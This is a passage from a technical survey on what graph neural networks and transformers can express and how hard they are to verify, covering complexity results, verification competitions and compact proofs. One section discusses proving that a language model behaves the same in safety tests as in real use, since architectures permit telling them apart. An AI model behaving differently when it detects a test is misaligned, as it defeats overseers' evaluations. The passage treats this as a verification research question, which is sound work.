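No experiment described here gives good reason to doubt a limit theorem. In one apparent exception, reported by Zopf, a one-layer GIN fitted MUTAG with 100% accuracy, although the colours from one round of refinement allow at most 95.7%. The network must therefore have received information beyond those colours. On BREC, Yu and colleagues' networks reached their theoretical limits but did not exceed them.

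Trained networks often fail well before a limit theorem applies to them, as Li and Cotterell's transformers did on languages outside LTL[P]. Whether a language was definable in LTL[P] still predicted whether the transformers would fail on it, probably because a function that no single network can compute at all lengths is also hard for a network trained on short strings to compute on longer ones.

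Trained networks only sometimes match the theorems about what they can express. Yang and colleagues' transformers learned to track alternating blocks at almost exactly the predicted depths. But PPGN failed to distinguish 37 CFI pairs that it can distinguish in theory, and networks with repeating sinusoidal encodings did not learn to recognize inputs of even length.

The theorems also suggest that conventional rotary encodings should help with the language "ends with a", because they let a head find the previous position on strings of limited length. Jerad and colleagues tried seven values of the constant that sets the speeds of rotation. At six of them, the networks handled longer strings in this language than networks without position encodings did.

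## How hard it is to check a network on every input

To verify a network on every allowed input, we can ask whether any input violates the requirement. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give the example of a GNN that looks for bots in a social network. One requirement is that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute. If x is the number of messages and an output y of at least 0.6 means "bot", a violation is an account in some graph with

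x ≥ 100 and y < 0.6.

Sälzer and colleagues translate the network and these two conditions into a single formula, in time polynomial in the size of the network. The requirement holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and any graph that satisfies the formula is a counterexample.

In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) reduce three kinds of question to satisfiability, using power plants as an example. Does the GNN classify every plant with over a thousand users as essential? Does every plant that it classifies as essential have at least three substations? Can it classify a wind farm of less than 12 megawatts as essential? Each question has a corresponding formula. The answer to either of the first two is yes if its formula is unsatisfiable, and the answer to the third is yes if its formula is satisfiable.

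### A small network checked by hand

Suppose the nodes of a graph are machines, with the label C for "compromised" and G for "gateway". A GNN with one layer computes

output(v) = σ( 1 − number of compromised neighbours of v ),

where σ is truncated ReLU, and an output of at least 1/2 means "safe". The requirement is that no machine labelled safe has a compromised gateway as a neighbour. We can check it in four steps:

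1. Translate the network. The output is 1 if v has no compromised neighbour and 0 otherwise, so the network computes the modal formula □¬C, where □ means "every neighbour satisfies".
2. Write down the requirement, with ◇ for "some neighbour satisfies": □¬C → ¬◇(C ∧ G).
3. Negate it: □¬C ∧ ◇(C ∧ G).
4. Search for a model. Start with a node v. The second half of the formula forces v to have a neighbour w that satisfies C and G. The first half then forces ¬C at w, which is a contradiction.

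The search had no alternatives left to try, so no graph satisfies the negated requirement, and the requirement holds on graphs of every size. The same method also finds errors. If the requirement is that a machine labelled safe is not itself compromised, the negation is □¬C ∧ C. A single compromised machine without neighbours satisfies this negation, and the network labels that machine safe, which breaks the requirement.

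The weights need not be round numbers. If training had produced σ(0.9 − 0.3 · number of compromised neighbours), a machine with one compromised neighbour would get 0.6 and count as safe. The formula for the network would then be "at most one neighbour satisfies C", and the search would find a two-node counterexample to the first requirement.

Schwarzentruber translates every GNN with truncated ReLU, rational weights and labels of 0 or 1 into a formula of a logic that extends graded modal logic with linear inequalities between counts, such as "at least twice as many red neighbours as blue ones". If M is a common denominator of the weights, every value after t layers is a multiple of 1/M^t between 0 and 1, so the formula can include a separate case for each possible value.

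### Feedforward networks

For feedforward networks with ReLU, deciding whether any input violates a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof for ReLU networks in 2017. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

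The certificate records, for each ReLU unit, whether its input is positive. Once we fix this pattern, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input or rule one out in polynomial time. Checking every input is hard because k units have up to 2^k patterns.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can turn an instance of 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula joins clauses such as "x or y or not z" by "and", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables and computes

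Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU( 1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃ ).

The second sum runs over the clauses, and l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the three parts of a clause, with 1 − z for "not z". Two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, the second sum lowers the output by the number of violated clauses. The output therefore stays below n/2 on every input exactly when the 3SAT formula is unsatisfiable.

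### Why expressive power makes checking harder

The network in this proof accepts only inputs that encode a solution to a 3SAT problem. Most hardness proofs for verification also build a network that accepts only inputs that encode a solution to some hard problem, so any procedure that checks networks would also solve that problem. The more properties of its input a network can test, the harder the problems we can encode.

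How hard it is to check a network on every input has little to do with how hard it is to run. Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out that a GNN without a readout can imitate one with a readout if the input contains extra edges between all pairs of nodes, and running the network is then hardly more difficult. The two cases still differ for verification, because the search must consider only graphs that contain all the extra edges, and a GNN without a readout can't check whether a graph contains them all.

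### GNNs with truncated ReLU

For GNNs with truncated ReLU, no readout and finitely many possible labels, searching for a violation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Schwarzentruber credits the completeness result, for both directed and undirected graphs, to a 2024 paper by Michael Benedikt, Chia-Hsuan Lu, Boris Motik and Tony Tan.

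A violating graph may be exponentially large, since a formula can force a node to have several neighbours, each of which must have neighbours of its own. But the search can store just one branch at a time by creating one neighbour, finishing everything below it, and erasing it before moving on to the next. If each node above the last level has two children, a tree with 30 levels below the root has over a billion leaves, but each branch from root to leaf has only 31 nodes.

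Counting makes the search harder because it links the neighbours to one another. For example, a node's red and non-red neighbours must add up to the same number as its large and non-large ones. Schwarzentruber sorts the neighbours into regions, one for each combination of properties, so twenty properties give more than a million regions. But if the formula counts d sets of neighbours, it is enough to consider solutions with at most 2d log₂(4d) non-empty regions, which is about 250 for d = 20.

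The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If too many regions are non-empty, two different collections of regions contribute the same amount to every count. We can then repeatedly remove one node from each region of the first collection and add one to each region of the second. This keeps every count the same and eventually empties a region.

For the lower bound, a short modal formula can force a tree in which each level branches on the value of one more true-or-false variable. The operators ◇ and □ then act as "there is" and "for all". The formula has a model exactly when a given statement that quantifies over these variables is true. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

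If labels can be arbitrary rational numbers, a single label can hold an unlimited amount of information. Limiting the number of neighbours per node keeps the problem decidable, but Sälzer proved in *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (November 2026) that the problem is outside PSPACE unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME is like NP, but with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. Together with an earlier upper bound, this shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, even if no node has more than three neighbours. Sälzer credits the idea for the proof to the model GPT-6 Astra.

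The proof stores the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of a label. Suppose the tape symbols are the digits 1 to 8, with 1 as the blank. A tape that reads 3, 5, 2 and then only blanks becomes 0.352111…. To put a 4 in front, the network adds 4 and divides by 10, which gives 0.4352111…. To remove the 3, it multiplies by 10 and subtracts 3. If it subtracts the wrong digit, the result falls outside the range from 1/9 to 8/9, so the network can detect the error.

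A run of the machine may have exponentially many steps, but the GNN has only polynomially many layers, so the graph represents the run as a binary tree. The root stores the first and last configurations of the run, each of its two children stores the first and last configurations of one half, and so on down to the leaves, which each store a single step. Each parent node checks that its children's halves fit together. A tree with 40 levels below the root covers about a trillion steps, and 40 rounds of message passing carry any error up to the root.

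### When no algorithm exists

For some classes of networks, the satisfiability problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every network in the class. One such class is GNNs that use truncated ReLU, run on undirected graphs, and can sum over both a node's neighbours and the whole graph in the same layer. A proof can start from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

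A GNN can add by counting nodes, but it also needs a way to multiply. Suppose it checks two conditions:

- each A-node has as many B-neighbours as there are C-nodes in the whole graph;
- each B-node has exactly one A-neighbour.

If both hold, the number of B-nodes is the number of A-nodes times the number of C-nodes. With 3 A-nodes and 4 C-nodes, for instance, there must be 12 B-nodes.

For the equation x² = 2y² + 1, let the graph have x nodes of colour X and y nodes of colour Y. Using the same two conditions, the network checks that there are x² nodes of colour U and y² nodes of colour V. A readout then tests whether the number of U-nodes is one more than twice the number of V-nodes. The solution x = 3, y = 2 gives an accepted graph with 3 + 2 + 9 + 4 = 18 nodes. The same method works for other equations, with more colours, so an algorithm that decides satisfiability for these GNNs would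 solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

With ordinary ReLU, satisfiability on undirected graphs is undecidable even without a readout, because values can grow without limit. A central node can count its C-neighbours and send the count to its A-neighbours, each of which compares it with the number of its own B-neighbours. If the two counts are equal at every A-neighbour, the central node can sum the B-neighbour counts to get the number of its A-neighbours multiplied by the number of its C-neighbours.

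This construction fails in directed graphs where nodes read only along outgoing edges. An A-node can still read a number from some node, but the network can't check that this is the same central node that reads the A-node. For ReLU, the problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, or NP-complete if the number of layers has a fixed bound. Schwarzentruber's version of the proof describes the values a node can have after t layers in terms of its label and a finite sum of values that nodes can have after fewer layers. Because messages never need to return along an edge, the proof can choose the neighbours independently.

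### Separating the two kinds of sums

The multiplication in the first undecidability proof needs a layer that compares a count of neighbours with a count of nodes in the whole graph. Many GNNs have no such layer because they only use a readout at the end. Until October 2026, it was unknown whether satisfiability is decidable for GNNs that sum over neighbours and over all nodes in separate layers. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is decidable for such GNNs with truncated ReLU.

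Presburger arithmetic is the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. A local Presburger quantifier compares counts among the neighbours of a node, as in "three times as many outgoing edges as incoming ones". A global quantifier compares counts over all nodes, as in "at least twice as many A-nodes as B-nodes". The logic of Benedikt and colleagues allows both kinds, but not in the same inequality.

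Earlier proofs for related logics used linear inequalities to describe how many nodes of each colour a graph can have. This approach doesn't extend directly, because local comparisons alone can produce combinations of numbers that linear inequalities can't describe. Benedikt and colleagues instead break the behaviour of each node into several components and describe the resulting structures. They prove that an algorithm exists, but not how fast it can be. If nodes read only along outgoing edges, the problem for the logic is NEXPTIME-complete, and it remains decidable even if one inequality mixes the two kinds of count.

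### Fixed precision

Deployed GNNs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes satisfiability decidable even for ordinary ReLU. The search can try every pair of numbers in the format to satisfy a condition such as "these two values add up to k". Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for GNNs without a readout on directed graphs, and their upper bound covers all common activation functions.

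Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that checking a graph neural network on every input becomes NEXPTIME-complete when the network has a readout. For the upper bound, they describe each kind of node by the values of all expressions that the network computes there. With 8-bit numbers and 100 expressions, there can be up to 2^800 kinds, and they use a formula of exponential length to express how many nodes of each kind a graph can have. The proof requires sums to stop at a maximum value instead of wrapping around. It also assumes a fixed order of addition and a rule for multiplying counts that fails in floating-point arithmetic.

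The lower bound comes from the problem of tiling a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid so that touching edges have matching colours. A GNN without a readout can't recognise a grid, because it gives the same output on the grid's unravelling, where "north, then east" and "east, then north" lead to different nodes. A GNN with a readout can limit the number of nodes to 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ, which forces the two paths to meet.

If we only want to rule out violations among graphs with at most N nodes, the problem is NP-complete, because a violating graph is itself a certificate of reasonable size. The table summarises the results for GNNs that aggregate by summation:

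| Activation | Readout | Numbers | Graphs | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | No | Exact, finitely many labels | Directed or undirected | PSPACE-complete |
| Truncated ReLU | No | Exact, any rational labels | Undirected, bounded number of neighbours | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Truncated ReLU | In separate layers | Exact, finitely many labels | Directed, read in both directions | Decidable |
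| Truncated ReLU | In the same layer | Exact, finitely many labels | Undirected | Undecidable |
| ReLU | No | Exact, finitely many labels | Directed, outgoing edges only | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ReLU | No | Exact, finitely many labels | Undirected | Undecidable |
| Any common function | No | Fixed number of bits | Directed | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU | Yes | Fixed number of bits | Directed | NEXPTIME-complete |
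| ReLU | Yes | Fixed number of bits | Directed, at most N nodes | NP-complete |

### Transformers

Transformers can also multiply counts, which makes satisfiability undecidable if they compute with exact numbers. In the model that Lin and Barceló describe, the transformer accepts if a weighted sum of the entries of the vector at the end marker is positive. Suppose a string has x a's and y b's, and let N be its length including the marker. A head that attends equally to all positions returns x/N. The feedforward network then writes this value at every a and 0 everywhere else, and a second such head returns

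x · (x/N) / N = x²/N².

The same method gives y²/N², and the marker, which occurs exactly once, gives 1/N². The transformer can therefore compute

( 1 − |x² − 2y² − 1| ) / N²,

which is positive exactly when x² = 2y² + 1. For aaabb, N is 6 and the result is 1/36. Equations of higher degree need more layers.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Marco Sälzer and colleagues proved the general result for transformers without position encodings or masks. These transformers can test any polynomial inequality between counts, whereas C-RASP programs can compare only linear combinations of counts.

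*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, an earlier paper by Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, showed that satisfiability is undecidable for the encoders usually studied in expressiveness theory. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic. The paper showed that it is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings and lies in NEXPTIME in others.

Fixed-precision transformers recognize the same languages as LTL[P], which is one explanation of why rounding helps with checking. If the automaton for a language in LTL[P] accepts at least one string, it accepts one no longer than its longest chain of states. Only finitely many strings therefore need to be checked, although there may be far too many to check in practice.

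A transformer can also be hard to check because it can describe a complicated language with few weights. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), by Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin, proves that checking is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose hard attention reads a single position. Checking them can therefore require an exponential amount of memory.

The difficulty arises because a small transformer can perform checks that require a very large finite automaton. For example, a string can list successive states of a memory with 2ⁿ cells, each with an n-bit address. An attention head can compare addresses bit by bit and find the latest earlier cell with the same address, so a small transformer can check that each cell changes correctly from one state to the next. A finite automaton that reads the same string needs a different state for each possible content of the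 memory. For n = 10 and one-bit cells, that is at least 2^1,024 states.

### What a complexity class implies for one network

All these classes describe how the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the network. The hardness proofs use networks built to encode tilings, equations or Turing machines, and a trained network may be much easier to check. The small GNN that labels machines as safe belongs to a family of GNNs for which checking is PSPACE-complete, but it took only a few lines to check.

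A procedure can succeed on many networks in an undecidable class, but no procedure can always stop and always be right. If the labels come from a finite set and the weights are rational, a program can try all graphs in order of size. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever.

An upper bound on complexity doesn't guarantee that checking is practical. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for graphs with a bounded number of nodes, for which the verification problem is only NP-complete. Its running time rose dramatically when the number of nodes increased from one to two.

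NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-complete problems, this is true only under the unproved assumption that P differs from NP, and for PSPACE-complete problems, only under the weaker but also unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, checking feedforward networks takes more than polynomial time, but this doesn't establish how much more. Researchers used to answer such questions with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. The network built from a 3SAT formula has two hidden units per variable and one per clause, so the hypothesis implied that checking a network with s hidden units takes time exponential in s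 in the worst case.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^( O( n log log n / √(log n) ) ).

The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and they work for clauses of any fixed length. According to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz), the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

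Exponential lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis, including the one for feedforward networks, therefore no longer have that support. But the exponent is only slightly smaller than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2^100 variables.

Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues prove that most lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. Applied to the construction above, their theorem rules out checking networks with s hidden units in time 2^(O(s^(1−ε))), up to a factor polynomial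 in network size.

The refutation does not automatically speed up verification. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms carry over to problems that reduce to 3SAT with few extra variables. For graph problems that require the chosen nodes to be connected, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, too many for the new bound to help. ReLU networks pose a similar obstacle because a translation has to encode a linear program over rational numbers as well as one choice per unit.

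The new bound also doesn't help at realistic sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type beat the best older ones on general 3SAT only above about 2^6,000 variables.

Whether P equals NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms would exist for checking feedforward networks and for checking quantised GNNs on graphs with at most N nodes. The undecidability results, and the lower bounds for NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems, would still hold.

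## What the theorems add to a guarantee about behaviour

A guarantee about behaviour is a claim that a particular trained network's output meets a requirement on every allowed input. An expressiveness theorem covers every setting of an architecture's weights, so it can supply only part of the argument for such a claim. It can show that no weights meet the requirement, extend a result from one input to others, or turn checking the requirement into a problem in logic. Each use needs further premises about the network, the inputs and the requirement.

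### Requirements that no weights can meet

Suppose a bank keeps a graph of accounts, with an edge between two accounts that have exchanged money, and wants a GNN to flag exactly the accounts that lie on a triangle. If all accounts start with the same label, a plain message-passing network cannot do this, because an account in a triangle and an account in a ring of six get the same output. The argument needs three premises:

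- The deployed network belongs to the class that the theorem covers. Account numbers or a precomputed triangle count among the inputs would take it out of that class.
- Both inputs can occur. Real accounts have balances and opening dates, and the theorem applies only if these match too.
- The requirement demands different outputs for the two accounts.

A network can meet the requirement "flag every account on a triangle" despite the theorem, by flagging accounts on the ring as well. It just can't catch every triangle and also avoid all false alarms. A bank that cares more about missed triangles can therefore accept false alarms on rings and still ask for a proof that the network meets the rest of the requirements.

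The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so a developer can use it before training, and it still holds after retraining. It also holds under rounding for this pair, because every node adds two copies of the same vector. For other pairs, rounding can matter because a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. If that order follows the account numbers, two nodes that should get equal values can end up on different sides of a threshold.

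### Carrying a result from one input to others

Indistinguishable inputs can also reduce the number of tests needed. A GNN with L layers and no readout gives the same output at all nodes that have the same colour after L rounds of colour refinement, in graphs of any size. For example, a GNN might have two layers and run on graphs with two possible labels and at most three neighbours per node. There are ten multisets of up to three labels, so there are at most 2 · 10 = 20 colours after one round. There are 1,771 multisets of up to three of these colours, so there are at most 2 · 1,771 = 3,542 colours after two rounds. One test for each colour therefore covers every such graph, provided that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A third layer raises the bound to about 15 billion.

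The network gives the same output for every input it cannot distinguish from the tested one, but that output may not be correct for all of them. If the bank's network correctly flags an account in a triangle, it also flags every account in the ring of six, where the flag is wrong. The tester must therefore also check that the requirement specifies the same output for all nodes of the same colour.

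A proof about one set of weights can show that a network gives the same output for different inputs, even when its architecture doesn't guarantee this. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that tries to prove that a fixed string "overwhelms" a trained transformer, meaning that the output stays the same whatever text follows the string, up to a set length. The proof relies on a worst-case form of the over-squashing that Barbero and colleagues observed. Stambler and colleagues have so far tested the algorithm on a one-layer transformer.

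### From a network to a formula

Translating a network into logic can give a procedure for checking it on all inputs. Chernobrovkin and colleagues describe a GNN trained to recognise dogs in a graph of people, animals, legs and furs. Let φ be the formula that is true of exactly the nodes the GNN accepts. Showing that "φ and not an animal" is unsatisfiable would prove that the GNN accepts only animals. If "φ and at most three legs" is unsatisfiable, the GNN has learned too narrow a concept, because three-legged dogs exist.

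Both requirements use labels that are already in the graph. The proof cannot show that the animals' labels are correct. Many requirements on a language model, such as "gives no harmful advice", have no corresponding label. Someone must first replace each of these requirements with a formal condition, and the guarantee then covers only that condition.

If a theorem also bounds the size of the smallest counterexample, a finite search is enough to find one or rule it out. For graphs with at most N nodes, the search can use an SMT solver, a program that looks for solutions to formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic conditions. The formula has one true-or-false unknown for each possible edge and one numerical unknown for each label. With 20 nodes there are 400 possible directed edges, counting loops, so there are 2^400 edge patterns. A good solver avoids trying most of them,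 but Chernobrovkin and colleagues showed with their prototype that such checks are still practical only for very small graphs.

The formula must also describe the arithmetic of the deployed network. Chernobrovkin and colleagues study quantised GNNs for this reason, and their experiments suggest that quantisation reduces accuracy only slightly. With 8-bit weights, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, and on a set of protein interactions it was largely maintained down to 6 bits. However, the software in these experiments keeps intermediate values in floating point between operations, and the logic is defined for a single number format throughout. A proof in the logic would therefore not apply directly to those networks.

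### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Developers would like to prove that a language model behaves in ordinary use as it does in safety tests. If the architecture couldn't distinguish a test prompt from a real one, the model would treat them the same whatever its weights. But this is almost never the case, because the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal vectors. Rounding must merge some prompts, but the pigeonhole argument doesn't show which ones, and nothing suggests that rounding merges test prompts with real ones.

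The theorems show that a model's architecture allows it to behave differently in tests and in use, not that it will. The developer can sometimes remove the difference between a test prompt and a real one before the model reads it. If a filter replaces every name and date with a fixed placeholder, two prompts that differ only in names and dates become identical, and the model gives them the same output probabilities whatever its weights. The filter can't make a test question look real if no real user would ask it.

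Otherwise the proof must use the weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to this at the scale of GPT-2, an early language model, but only for the small task of choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani removed the model's layer normalisation, replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program, and retrained only the weights that write out the program's result. The final circuit has three connections. A verifier proved that the circuit chooses the correct mark for each of 1,280 listed prompts, and that its choice stays the same when changing irrelevant parts of a prompt gives another prompt on the list.

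The proof also covers a continuous range of changes to the circuit's last internal vector. The scores of the two marks are linear functions of this vector, with weights u and u′. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the gap between the scores shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of u and u′. With a gap of 0.3 and a sum of 20, for example, the choice stays the same for any ε below 0.015. The smallest such limit across the prompts was 0.01515.

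All these checks took 67 seconds. But the result covers only the listed prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside the list. The result also applies to the altered model, not the original. For a nearly identical task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

### What verifiers can prove about given weights

Verifiers have gone further with image classifiers and controllers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task specifies a network, a region of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. The tool must prove that the requirement holds or find a counterexample.

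The most successful tools compute bounds on each unit and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1.5. Each unit is at most 1, so the first bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. If we split on the sign of x, one unit is 0 in each case, so the sum is at most 1 and the requirement is proved.

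The table gives some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Requirement | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a region | 80 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds in the whole state space | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 |
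| ViT | Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage is not an estimate of how many requirements are provable in practice, because the proposers chose the tasks. For the vision transformers, for instance, they removed images that a standard attack or a simple bound could settle. They also replaced layer normalisation to make the networks easier to verify.

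Most of the image requirements are local, meaning that each covers infinitely many inputs, but only ones close to a given image. Proving even these can take a lot of computation. One of the proposers used α,β-CROWN to check 60,000 such requirements on classifiers trained to be verifiable, and about 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. One of these classifiers was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images but provably robust on only 66.0%.

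The benchmark closest to language is meant to guarantee that a filter recognises every way of asking a chatbot whether it is human, but its formal requirement leaves out much of that goal. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the vector. The requirement covers every point in the smallest box around the vectors of a sentence's generated paraphrases. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produces the vectors.

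None of these methods relies on a theorem about what an architecture can distinguish, because the tools work directly with the weights. The hardness proofs are useful for testing verifiers, though. One benchmark consists of ReLU networks built from 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of which are satisfiable. Since the answers are known in advance, the benchmark can reveal errors in the verifiers.

Such errors are common. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. A new tool, Agate, had 955, partly because of a late bug. A guarantee therefore also depends on the software that produced it. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools that report no violation to supply a proof that another program can check.

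### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a network computes 0.99995x for x between 0 and 1, and the output must stay below 1. The requirement holds in exact arithmetic, but if a judge allows an error of 0.0001, x = 1 counts as a violation because 0.99995 is within 0.0001 of the limit. One tool could then prove the requirement while another refutes it, and both answers would count as correct.

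Earlier competitions had this problem. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is itself rounded, so results very close to the limit can still depend on the software or hardware.

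A proof can account for rounding. PyRAT, the tool in third place, computes bounds that remain valid for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Somani's proof instead concerns exact fractions, and separate tests check that the exported circuit agrees with the PyTorch model. If a proof shows that the exact output satisfies a limit by some margin, the rounded output also satisfies it as long as the total rounding error is smaller than that margin. A theorem about exactly equal outputs has no such margin, so even the smallest rounding difference can make the outputs unequal.

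### The network and the system around it

A language model outputs probabilities, and a separate step draws each token at random. Two prompts with identical probabilities can still get different responses. A requirement on responses must therefore limit the probability of a violation or fix how the system chooses tokens. If a forbidden response has a one-in-a-million probability, we should expect about a thousand of them in a billion conversations.

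Each token a model generates becomes part of its next input, so a proof about one pass through the network is not a proof about a whole response. A model that writes intermediate steps can solve problems that a single pass cannot. If the model uses tools, its input also includes the tools' output. A network that cannot recognise triangles can send the graph to a program that counts them, so an impossibility theorem about the network doesn't apply to the combined system. Two identical requests can also produce different responses if a web search returns different pages.

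Control engineers face the same problem in a simpler form. A controller's output changes the state of a vehicle, and that state becomes the controller's next input. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a competition for verification tools in this "closed-loop" setting, where the tools must check the network together with the equations that describe the vehicle. This requires a mathematical model of the network's surroundings, which for a language model with web access would have to cover much of the internet.

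### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

Some guarantees concern average performance instead of every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on accuracy, using knowledge of how the network works to shorten the proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. Average accuracy across the networks was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

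The attention head turned out to favour larger numbers and to copy what it attends to. When a number increases by 1, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. A proof can therefore look only at sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one competitor), and assume the worst about order. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the weight matrices with simpler approximations:

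| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also approximating two parts of the network | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy falls quickly. Gross and colleagues attribute this to "structureless errors", small parts of the weights that no one can explain. A proof must assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel out in practice. With cruder bounds on the errors, some of the short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

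Later work has tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If this description is off by at most ε at one layer, and the next layer stretches distances by a factor of at most K, then the error at the next layer is at most Kε plus any new error there. With K = 3, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 590 after ten layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds within a single feedforward layer but none for the whole model.

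Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole network over a region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this method and compact proofs both work only on small models so far.

### Query languages for networks

Instead of writing a new program for each requirement, a developer could state the requirement as a query, as users of a database do. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare two ways to do this for feedforward ReLU networks. In a black-box language, formulas can use the function F that the network computes, and variables stand for real numbers. For example,

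∀x ( d(x, a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ )

means that the output changes by less than δ whenever the input stays within distance ε of a.

In a white-box language, the structure is the network itself, a graph with weighted edges, and variables stand for its units. The language, FO(SUM), extends first-order logic with arithmetic and sums over units. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the formula

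b(out) + Σₓ w(x, out) · ReLU( w(in, x) · val + b(x) ) > 0

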